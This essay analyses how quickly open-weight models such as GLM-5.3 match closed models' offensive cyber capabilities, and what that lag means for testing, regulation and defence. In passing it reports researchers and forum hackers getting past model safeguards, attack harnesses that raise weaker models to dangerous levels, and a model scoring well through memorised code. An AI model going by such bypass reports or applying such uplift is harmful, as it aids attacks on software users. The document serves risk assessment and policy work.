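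Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated that open-weight models trail the best models by 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks. Its study used 291 tasks and tested ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Since 2024, the length of the tasks the best models can manage has also doubled every 5.7 months, so open-weight models can manage tasks half as long.

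An attacker may be able to make up for such a lag by letting the model work for longer. When its budget rose from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex went from managing tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours to managing tasks that take 10.5 hours, an improvement that would otherwise take about ten months of progress. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI puts the cost at $0.28 a task for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. But more tokens don't always make up for the lag, since V4 Pro fell behind on the long attack even with a limit of 100 million.

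The newest estimates are for GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, find that it scores as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests as closed models did six to seven months earlier. CAISI estimates a lag of around four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Cyber lag |
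| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, internal tests | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research (The Decoder) | Several, up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, long attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
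| CAISI (AsiaOne) | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in general capabilities was four months on Epoch AI's index in the spring and 93 days by Raschka's measure in December. The general lag is therefore a reasonable first guess for the lag in hacking skills, but it may be two or three months too short, especially for long attacks.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

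In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

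Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was among those with early access. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the increase equally to the model and to better techniques for directing such models and filtering out their false alarms. Defenders therefore need some time to learn to use a new model, just as attackers do.

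On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). They became available there 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Anthropic's announcement.

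Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training rather than a new base model, and says that cyber capability developed faster than the company had expected. GLM-5.3's weights were released ten weeks after GLM-5.2's, and the ExploitBench score rose from 24% to 54%. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found the new model more than twice as capable at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A dangerous skill can therefore improve sharply without the long training run that outsiders might watch for.

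Any developer could have tried the same thing once GLM-5.2's weights were public. But the training required more simulated tasks than Z.ai's staff could build, so they used AI agents to build more. A small developer would probably have found that difficult. Running GLM-5.3 is easier than making it, but still takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, about seven times what the best gaming graphics card has. Hugging Face has counted about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user may account for many of them, and lists only three fine-tuned versions.

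### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) repeats an earlier judgement that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Anthropic largely agrees. AsiaOne reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Fasano and colleagues write that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in contrasting them with open ones, but Lambert, who supports open models, reached the same conclusion.

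Epoch AI's index gives a less certain answer because the result depends on when its estimated lag of six to seven months is counted from. Counting back from the release of the weights gives a date between late January and late February, so GLM-5.3 would still have been short of Mythos Preview. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, gives a range from mid-March to mid-April, which includes the date of Anthropic's announcement. The October count fits better with Mantell and Stewart (2026), who compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models of 6–7 months ago in *The Epoch Brief*. CAISI's estimate of four months leads back to late April, after Mythos Preview had appeared.

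How GLM-5.3 compares with closed models also depends on the skill. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored only 54% on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them, far below Fable 5's 78% and Sol's 77%. These figures come from Z.ai. Both closed models are newer than Mythos Preview, so a model could trail them and still match the level Mythos Preview had reached in April.

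There is less evidence on long attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several stages, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, completed nine out of ten in a separate test, but the scenarios were not identical. Irregular first saw a similar progression in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3's weights.

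*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another reason for caution. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model was helped by code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without much skill at analysing unfamiliar programs, so some scores probably overstate what models could do with private software. Closed models also use remembered code, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

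On balance, GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws and come close at exploiting them. It is not yet known whether it could carry a long attack as far.

### How the forecasts of timing did

If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, its release date shows how accurate the lags that forecasters could have used would have been. The table gives the date each lag predicts, counting from 7 April.

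| Lag | Length | Expected match for Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General, Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Early August 2026 |
| Cyber, AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Early August to early November 2026 |
| Cyber, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | Late September 2026 |
| General, Lambert, February 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Early October 2026 to early January 2027 |
| Cyber, AISI, 2025 models | 6 to 10 months | Early October 2026 to early February 2027 |
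| What happened | 4.7 months | 28 August 2026 |

Epoch AI's general lag was three weeks too short, closer than Lyptus Research's cyber estimate, which was a month too long. AISI's range contained the actual date, and a defender who had planned for the short end of that range would have been ready in time. But for anyone who relied on AISI's measurements from 2025, the match would have come almost six weeks early, at the least. One case can't show which method is best, and a stricter definition of a match would favour the longer lags.

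Anthropic's forecast in April was vaguer, saying only that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes security agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious actors. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get round GLM-5.2's safeguards.

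Z.ai's two extra weeks of safety work in August did little to change that. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

### What followed in the autumn

Forecasts of harm varied more than forecasts of timing. In April forecasts that Lambert collected, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", and Anthropic said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Lambert had argued against such alarm that month in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, though the case seemed less hypothetical than earlier worries about open models. In early October, when GLM-5.3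 had been available for more than a month, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had been released openly in April. In Lambert's view, cyber incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

Within weeks, a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software had become known as "Black October", and the companies that help victims recover from attacks were under strain. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new techniques, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

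The Five Eyes forecast therefore held up well, since the rise began less than three months after it. The predictions of disaster have not come true so far. Lambert's prediction of an acceleration looks more accurate, but on 30 October Lambert was "nervous" about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and gives more credit to people in the AI safety community who predicted a period of instability.

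The limited damage in the autumn does not show what an open release in April would have done. Wiblin and Mowshowitz imagined attackers getting Mythos immediately, before anyone had used it for defence. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had already had nearly five months to look for flaws and had found thousands. The damage may have been limited because the danger was always exaggerated, or because the delay worked.

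Finding a flaw does not protect users until they receive the fix. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test of the period between the publication of a Firefox security fix and its delivery as an update. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the browser during that period, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos Preview could do the same for 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The two results are not comparable as success rates, but they show that an ability Anthropic had described in a restricted model in June was available in a downloadable one by the end of August. They do not show that anyone has used it. Lambert notes that a criminal with a working browser attack would still have to bring victims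 within its reach.

### What nobody can yet attribute to open-weight models

The rise in attacks began in September, just after GLM-5.3's release, but the timing alone doesn't show that the release caused it. The National Cyber Security Centre said attackers were using either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other companies' models, but didn't say how many used each. If most used resold access, the rise would have happened without any open-weight release. Other open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, had also been available for months, and attackers who started work with them in June might not have been ready until September.

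Large losses are not good evidence of how far dangerous capabilities have spread either. The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. A security executive told The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool in the case was one of Binance's own. OpenAI's agents carried out the year's best-known AI break-in, at Hugging Face in July, during a test. Counting attacks also misses whatever harm open models prevent. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

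The count of disclosed vulnerabilities is ambiguous for a similar reason. Defenders with better tools disclose more flaws, so the count rises when defence is working. It is a poor measure of harm unless someone also counts how many of those flaws attackers used before they were fixed.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because developers of closed models can record and report misuse, while someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record. Documented cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, and a shortage of documented cases with open models is weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

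### Biology

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain biological weapons. No earlier model had raised this level of concern at Anthropic. Steven Adler, who had led tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, argued in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025) that similar models would soon follow, including ones that anyone could download. He pointed to how quickly DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Anthropic had tested a DeepSeek model and found almost no safeguards against sensitive biological questions, though the model was not yet very capable in that field.

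No one seems to have measured the open-weight lag for biology as they have for cyber. The nearest substitute is general science, where CAISI had found Kimi K2 Thinking close to GPT-5 by the end of 2025. GPT-5 is newer than Claude Opus 4, so an open-weight model had probably reached Opus 4's level in general science within about seven months of Opus 4's release. This lag is a poor guide to weapons work, which depends on specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out of the training data or that a general test may not cover. AISI also says that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities.

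It would be hard to measure directly how many months after the first closed model an open-weight model acquired a capability, because the first date is uncertain. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had the capability, but that doesn't show that it did. Adler adds that Anthropic may not have pushed its models to their limits, in which case the capability could have arrived before the warning. Biological tests mostly ask for plans and answers, since nobody can safely ask volunteers to carry out the whole process. In cyber tests, an attack on a simulated network either works or fails, and a computer can check thousands of attempts.

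Biological attacks also require physical work, which can delay harm after a model spreads. Someone with a capable hacking model can attack at once over the internet, whereas a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Adler accepts that materials may be a larger obstacle than Anthropic believed, and that few people want to cause such harm. The time between an open release and any misuse is therefore likely to be longer for biology than for hacking, and far less predictable.

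A period without an attack is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of an attack were 5% a year, 18 months would pass without one 93% of the time. At 20% a year, that would still happen 72% of the time. Monthly incident counts in cyber can show within one season whether a forecast was too alarming, but the same check could take decades in biology.

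## How much warning the lag leaves for testing and rules

If an open-weight model matches a closed one after five months, defenders may have less than five months to prepare, because they may hear about the capability late and they need some of the time to test the model and act on the results. Pilz and colleagues argue that protective measures depend on how long a harmful capability takes to spread from the large developer that discovers it to malicious or irresponsible users. Some parts of that period are easier to lengthen than others.

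### Adding up the lead time

Let W be the warning people have before the first model with a capability exists, H the time its developer then keeps the model private, and L the lag between its announcement and the first equivalent that anyone can run without safeguards. Then

lead time = W + H + L

If testing takes time T and the response takes time R, the time to spare is

margin = W + H + L − T − R

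A negative margin means that the capability is freely available before the defences are ready.

W may be close to zero because, as Pilz and colleagues note, a capability can emerge abruptly even while performance improves smoothly. H counts as warning only for people the developer tells, and anyone who hears of the model after its announcement has to subtract that delay from L.

GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so L was 4.7 months if the two models count as equivalent. Few people could use all of that time. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the European Commission confirmed only on 1 June that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos Preview. The next day, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White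 House, 2026), which gave officials 30 days to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws and 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining new models.

| Who | Starting point | Days left before GLM-5.3's weights came out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing | Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 143 |
| European Commission | Agreement on access, 1 June | 88 |
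| US clearinghouse for software flaws | Deadline for forming it, 2 July | 57 |
| US framework for examining models | Deadline for designing it, 1 August | 27 |
| People who waited for news of an open-weight equivalent | Announcement of GLM-5.3, 14 August | 14 |

Mozilla was in the best position. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, so testing and repair took at most 23 days after the announcement. With W and H set to zero, the margin for those bugs was 120 days. A company that then needed 90 days to install the updates had a month to spare, while one that needed six months was about two months late.

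Even the last group had some help. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, when it announced the model. But two weeks is very little time for an organisation that has not yet decided who should use such a tool.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' lead might have been enough for the defenders of important software, because they could use the model privately to find and repair flaws in their own code. Biological defences, such as vaccines and stockpiles of equipment, take much longer. If a response takes two years and the lag is five months, the remaining 19 months have to come from W and H. Work on such defences therefore has to start well before anyone has built the model.

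W also depends on what developers are willing to tell governments. Less than two weeks after signing the June order, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a company might hesitate to report dangerous biological abilities in its next model if it expects a similar reaction.

The final part of R, getting a repair to users, can itself create a danger, because attackers can study a published fix before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn published Firefox fixes into an attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome ship updates once a week. If a fix is equally likely to become public at any point in the week and ships with the next update, an attacker who needs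 two days will have an attack ready before the update ships for about 71% of fixes.

### The periods that policies assume

Under the US framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". PPC Land describes the window as 30 days before public release, but the order's wording could give officials much more time. If the framework had existed in the spring, the government could have received Mythos Preview in early March, a month before Anthropic announced it. The 30 days would have counted towards H and raised the government's lead time to 173 days.

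Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. It adds that American developers may feel obliged to take part because refusing risks closer scrutiny. A Chinese company that publishes its weights has less reason to worry about that scrutiny. The framework therefore helps officials anticipate a capability in an American closed model, but they may have no early access to the open-weight model that later spreads it.

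Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help improve the next one (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. If AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, 14-day waits add up to 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months.

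Amodei's wait would postpone the next capability and so give testers more time to look for it. It would not by itself lengthen the lag for a model that is already public. The wait might also be longer than the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, so if a leading company released a model straight after training and then waited 90 days before using it for research, other developers could be using an open-weight equivalent before the wait ended.

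Another of Amodei's proposals, having evaluators work inside the companies, would lengthen the lead time more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes it in its five principles for legislation, and Amodei had earlier called for these evaluators to have employee-like access. They could see a new capability while the model is still private, so their lead time would include H too. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

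The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Act sets no waiting period between the notice and the model's release. The notice concerns the size of the training run, which is a weak indicator of particular skills.

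Outside testers have often needed more than two weeks to publish their results. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and Anthropic followed on 29 September. AsiaOne reported Irregular's results on 29 October, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation the next day, according to 日本時事新聞.

| Period | Length |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days |
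| Notice to the European Commission | Up to 2 weeks after reaching the limit |
| Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 to partners before publishing its weights | 2 weeks |
| GLM-5.3's weights to CAISI's results | 20 days |
| US government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
| GLM-5.3's weights to Anthropic's results | 32 days |
| GLM-5.3's weights to reports of Irregular's and the Japanese institute's results | 62 and 63 days |
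| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days |

The figures for outside testers include the time they spent writing and waiting to publish, so the tests probably took less time. Some testers may also have started late. Even so, 30 days looks enough for a focused test by a prepared team, but rather short for several teams to check each other's work. The results can also go out of date quickly. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 only ten weeks after those of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The Japanese evaluation appeared when GLM-5.3 was almost ten weeks old, and GLM-5.4 came out in November.

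### Why planning for the average lag fails

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the lag for a dangerous capability has a median of 5 months and a 90% range of about 2 to 12 months. Let it follow a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The chance that the lag is shorter than t months is then

Φ(ln(t/5) / 0.545)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. These figures roughly match the spread of the measured lags, but nobody has fitted this curve to data on dangerous capabilities.

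| Time that testing and response take after the announcement | Chance that the capability spreads first |
| --- | --- |
| 2 months | 5% |
| 3 months | 17% |
| 4 months | 34% |
| 5 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 63% |

A defender who needs three months will be late about one time in six, even though the typical lag is five months. A few very long lags pull the mean up to 5.8 months, and a defender who takes that long will be late 61% of the time. To be ready in nine cases out of ten, defenders have to finish within two and a half months.

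A month can make a large difference. The same defender's chance of being late falls from 17% to 5% if early access lets them start one month before the announcement, and rises to 34% if a dispute about access delays them by a month.

Defenders also have to prepare for more than one capability. If five capabilities had independent lags, the chance that at least one would spread within three months would be about 62%. The real figure is probably lower, because the same few laboratories publish most of the strong open-weight models and their delays tend to coincide.

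GLM-5.3's lag of 4.7 months is close to the assumed median, so it can't show whether short lags are as rare as the curve implies. The curve also leaves out the possibility that the large laboratories stop publishing weights, which would make very long lags more likely.

### The first developer and the hundredth

For misuse, the important date is when the first uncontrolled copy appears, because every attacker can download it. In the earlier example of 300 independent developers who each need at least three months, the first succeeds after three months and two days, while the median developer takes 17.6 months. If the first developer published its weights, defences timed for the median developer would be more than a year late.

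How soon the typical developer gains the capability affects the workload of testers and regulators. In the same example, about 105 of the 300 developers have the capability after a year. If a single team started testing when the first developer succeeded and needed 20 days for each model, it would have tested about 14 models by the end of that year. Ten such teams could in principle have kept up if every developer had come forward.

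Once someone publishes a model's weights, testers face an enormous number of variants instead of hundreds of separate models. At 20 days each, one team would need more than 16,000 years to test the 300,000 derivatives that Alibaba counts for Qwen. Most of them aren't worth a full test, but testers need a way to choose the ones that are.

Even a much smaller testing load would be difficult to handle today. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that neither the US government nor outside testing organisations are ready to evaluate models at scale before release.

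### What a compute threshold misses

Regulators have tried to limit their workload by looking only at models that took a very large amount of computing power to train. Kembery gives three reasons this approach is attractive: only a few companies can pay for such large training runs, regulators can estimate a model's abilities from the size of its run before the run finishes, and large data centres are hard to hide.

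Small developers are far below the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations. A developer with $1 million can buy about 10²³, or 1% of the limit. Some important base models are below it too. Pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 30% of the limit. That estimate is based on six operations per active parameter per token, with 15.5 trillion tokens and about 32 billion of the model's trillion parameters active for each token.

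Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The s1 project turned a Qwen model into a reasoning model with about seven chip-hours of training, a tiny fraction of that amount. An experienced team can therefore change what a model does without a regulator noticing.

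Lowering the threshold would bring the workload back. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the central guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, regulators who set a limit of 10²⁵ operations to catch a capability today would have to lower it to 10²³ in two years. The new limit would cover any developer with $1 million to spend, and most of those developers would be training harmless models.

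Compute thresholds still help regulators find the large developers, who usually reach new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of these developers to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". That is a reasonable case for keeping the thresholds, as long as nobody assumes a model is safe because it falls below them.

### Abilities that people add after the test

A test measures what a model can do with the tools and instructions the testers gave it. Other people may later get better performance from the same weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements non-model gains, meaning gains that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. It describes three main kinds.

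An inference gain comes from having the model compute more each time it answers. A new method for combining many attempts at a problem let Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

A systems gain comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, detailed prompts, narrow fine-tuning or software that coordinates several copies. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such system to find a previously unknown software flaw. Once someone publishes how to build such a system, others can copy it freely.

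An asset gain comes from something scarce, such as classified data or special equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Few people have access to secret data, so asset gains matter more for governments than for hundreds of small developers.

Hacking provides an example. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models for its Cyber Weapon Index, which combines a score for finding flaws with a score for how far a model gets in breaking into a network. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to complete a whole attack unaided, while Claude Sonnet scored 13. Sonnet performed comparably to Mythos when the testers connected it to an attack harness, which is software that links a model to hacking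 tools and helps it recover from mistakes.

Booz Allen also expected most of the other 17 models to match Mythos within six months. The result with Sonnet suggests that an attacker with a good harness need not wait that long. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". The firm sells cyber defence to governments, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. One pairing of a model with a harness also doesn't show that every weak model would improve as much. But a tester who had examined Sonnet alone would have badly underestimated what attackers could do with it.

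How long a test result stays valid depends on the distance between what the model can do now and the level that would be dangerous. Let h be the length of the tasks a model can manage when tested, h* the length that would be dangerous, and d the time in which better tools and larger budgets double h. The result then stays valid for

d · log₂(h*/h)

In an invented example, a model manages four-hour tasks, danger begins at 16 hours, and h doubles every six months, so the test result stays valid for a year. If someone publishes a harness that immediately quadruples h, the result expires that day. The earlier finding that a fivefold larger token budget took GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1-hour to 10.5-hour tasks suggests that such a sudden jump is realistic.

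The developer of a closed model can respond to a new test by tightening the model's safeguards, but for an open-weight model the test can only serve as a warning.

Goemans and colleagues argue that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even though the highest abilities remain at the frontier. They are answering the objection that the base model still limits what any tools can achieve, since many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. The Sonnet and Qwen3-4B results support their argument on particular tasks, but neither shows that a weak model can match a strong one in general.

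### Tests that remain practical

Testers can still examine the base models from which most variants descend. About eight record-setting open-weight models appear each year, and a single team could test them all in 160 days if each took 20 days. To learn what variants might do, the team would have to remove each model's safeguards, fine-tune it for the dangerous task and attach the best available harness. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend that CAISI prepare open-model tests that assume built-in safeguards will fail, because nobody can develop such tests at the last minute.

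No team can try everything, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time. The browser experiment shows why the answer should include the budget. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, most of it on preparation and early trials, before they could produce successful attacks for about $1,000 each. They spent around another $100,000 on Chrome without success, but caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

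A developer may publish a base model's weights before anyone outside has tested them, and later training can change the test results, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Testers therefore have to repeat their tests after any major round of post-training, and they should watch public code sites and leaderboards for new techniques, as Goemans and colleagues propose.

Sampling can show how common a problem is among the variants. If 1% of them have a dangerous ability, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only 30 variants out of 300,000 have it, the same sample has a 3% chance of including any, and testers would need to examine nearly 30,000 to reach 95%. Testers who find nothing in a sample therefore learn little about the most capable variant, which is the one an attacker would look for. They can improve their odds by choosing popular models and those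 advertised for security work, but they cannot sample variants that people never upload.

The third approach is to keep a fixed set of dangerous tasks and run every important new model on it. Epoch AI does something similar for hacking in general with its index of cyber tests. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", is a simple test of one capability. Its author doubted Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos, and collected nine bugs that Mythos had found, along with the code as it was before each fix. The author checked that Claude Opus could understand each bug when pointed to it, then asked other models to find the bugs without help.

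Anyone can repeat such a test cheaply, but nine bugs are too few to reliably rank models of similar ability. A model with a 50% chance of finding each bug would typically score between three and six, so a difference of two bugs could easily be luck. Finding a bug is also easier than building an attack with it. And since the bugs and their repairs are public, later models may find the bugs only because their training data included them, so testers need to keep some tasks secret and add new ones.

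A fixed test is most useful if testers also run it on closed models, because the lag starts when a closed model passes. By the time an open-weight model passes, the capability is already publicly available. On the illustrative curve above, defenders who wanted a 90% chance of being ready in time would have about two and a half months from the closed model's pass.

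## Whether to lengthen the delay or prepare for its end

A delay of two and a half months may be enough to repair a browser, but not to develop a vaccine. Governments can try to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities for longer, or they can get defences ready sooner. People who agree on how fast AI spreads still disagree about which deserves more effort.

### The case for restricting access

In a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded Scale AI, argued for nonproliferation. They want to keep AI that could help cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other malicious people. Toner describes the three parts of their plan:

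- Compute security: governments track where advanced chips are, so that they can stop the chips from reaching the wrong people.
- Information security: developers lock down the weights of any model that people could badly misuse.
- AI safeguards: developers make their models less likely to help with an attack.

The plan resembles the controls on ingredients for nuclear and chemical weapons. Chip controls slow replication, guarding model weights prevents theft and leaks, and safeguards limit what customers can do with a closed model. None of this helps once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, so the plan also requires developers not to publish them.

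Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. She agrees that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would try them, that society can't reliably stop them today, and that a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions.

That last point explains why some people find it intolerable for such a capability to spread widely. Suppose 100 million people can use a model that helps design a pathogen, one in a million of them attempts an attack, and defences stop 99% of attempts. That makes 100 attempts, one of which succeeds. A society might not be able to absorb an engineered pandemic as it could a single successful hack.

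Opponents of restriction often point to encryption, which the US government tried and failed to control in the 1990s. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread made online banking possible. If the software had been better at breaking codes than at making them, the failure to control it would have been a disaster. Advocates of restriction think AI for designing weapons is more like code-breaking software.

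In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that governments will restrict powerful AI whatever the critics say, because states don't tolerate threats to their monopoly on force. Leicht doesn't welcome this, and worries that intelligence agencies and political appointees will decide in secret who may use the best models.

### Toner's reply

Toner objects to making the restriction permanent. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb keeps falling, so control becomes more invasive and less effective every year. At first, inspectors only have to watch large stockpiles and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

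The cost of a given AI capability keeps falling, which didn't happen with nuclear technology. Toner thinks a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. Chip controls may limit who can build the largest clusters, but they can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement.

Leicht disputes the assumption that control must weaken. A government that controlled the best AI could use it to watch for other people's training runs, monitor where chips go and widen its own lead, so a lockdown might last. But this would take a lot of surveillance, so Toner's objection that it would be invasive still applies even if Leicht is right that it could work.

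Toner would rather use the delay as an adaptation buffer, and she describes two ways to enlarge it. Developers can hold back open versions of new capabilities for a while, as most leading companies already do by keeping their best models closed. Testers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. In the lead-time sum, holding models back adds to H or L, and earlier forecasts add to W.

Toner's example of a forecast comes from biology. Some companies run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. When OpenAI released Deep Research, it reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun and that work on defences should start.

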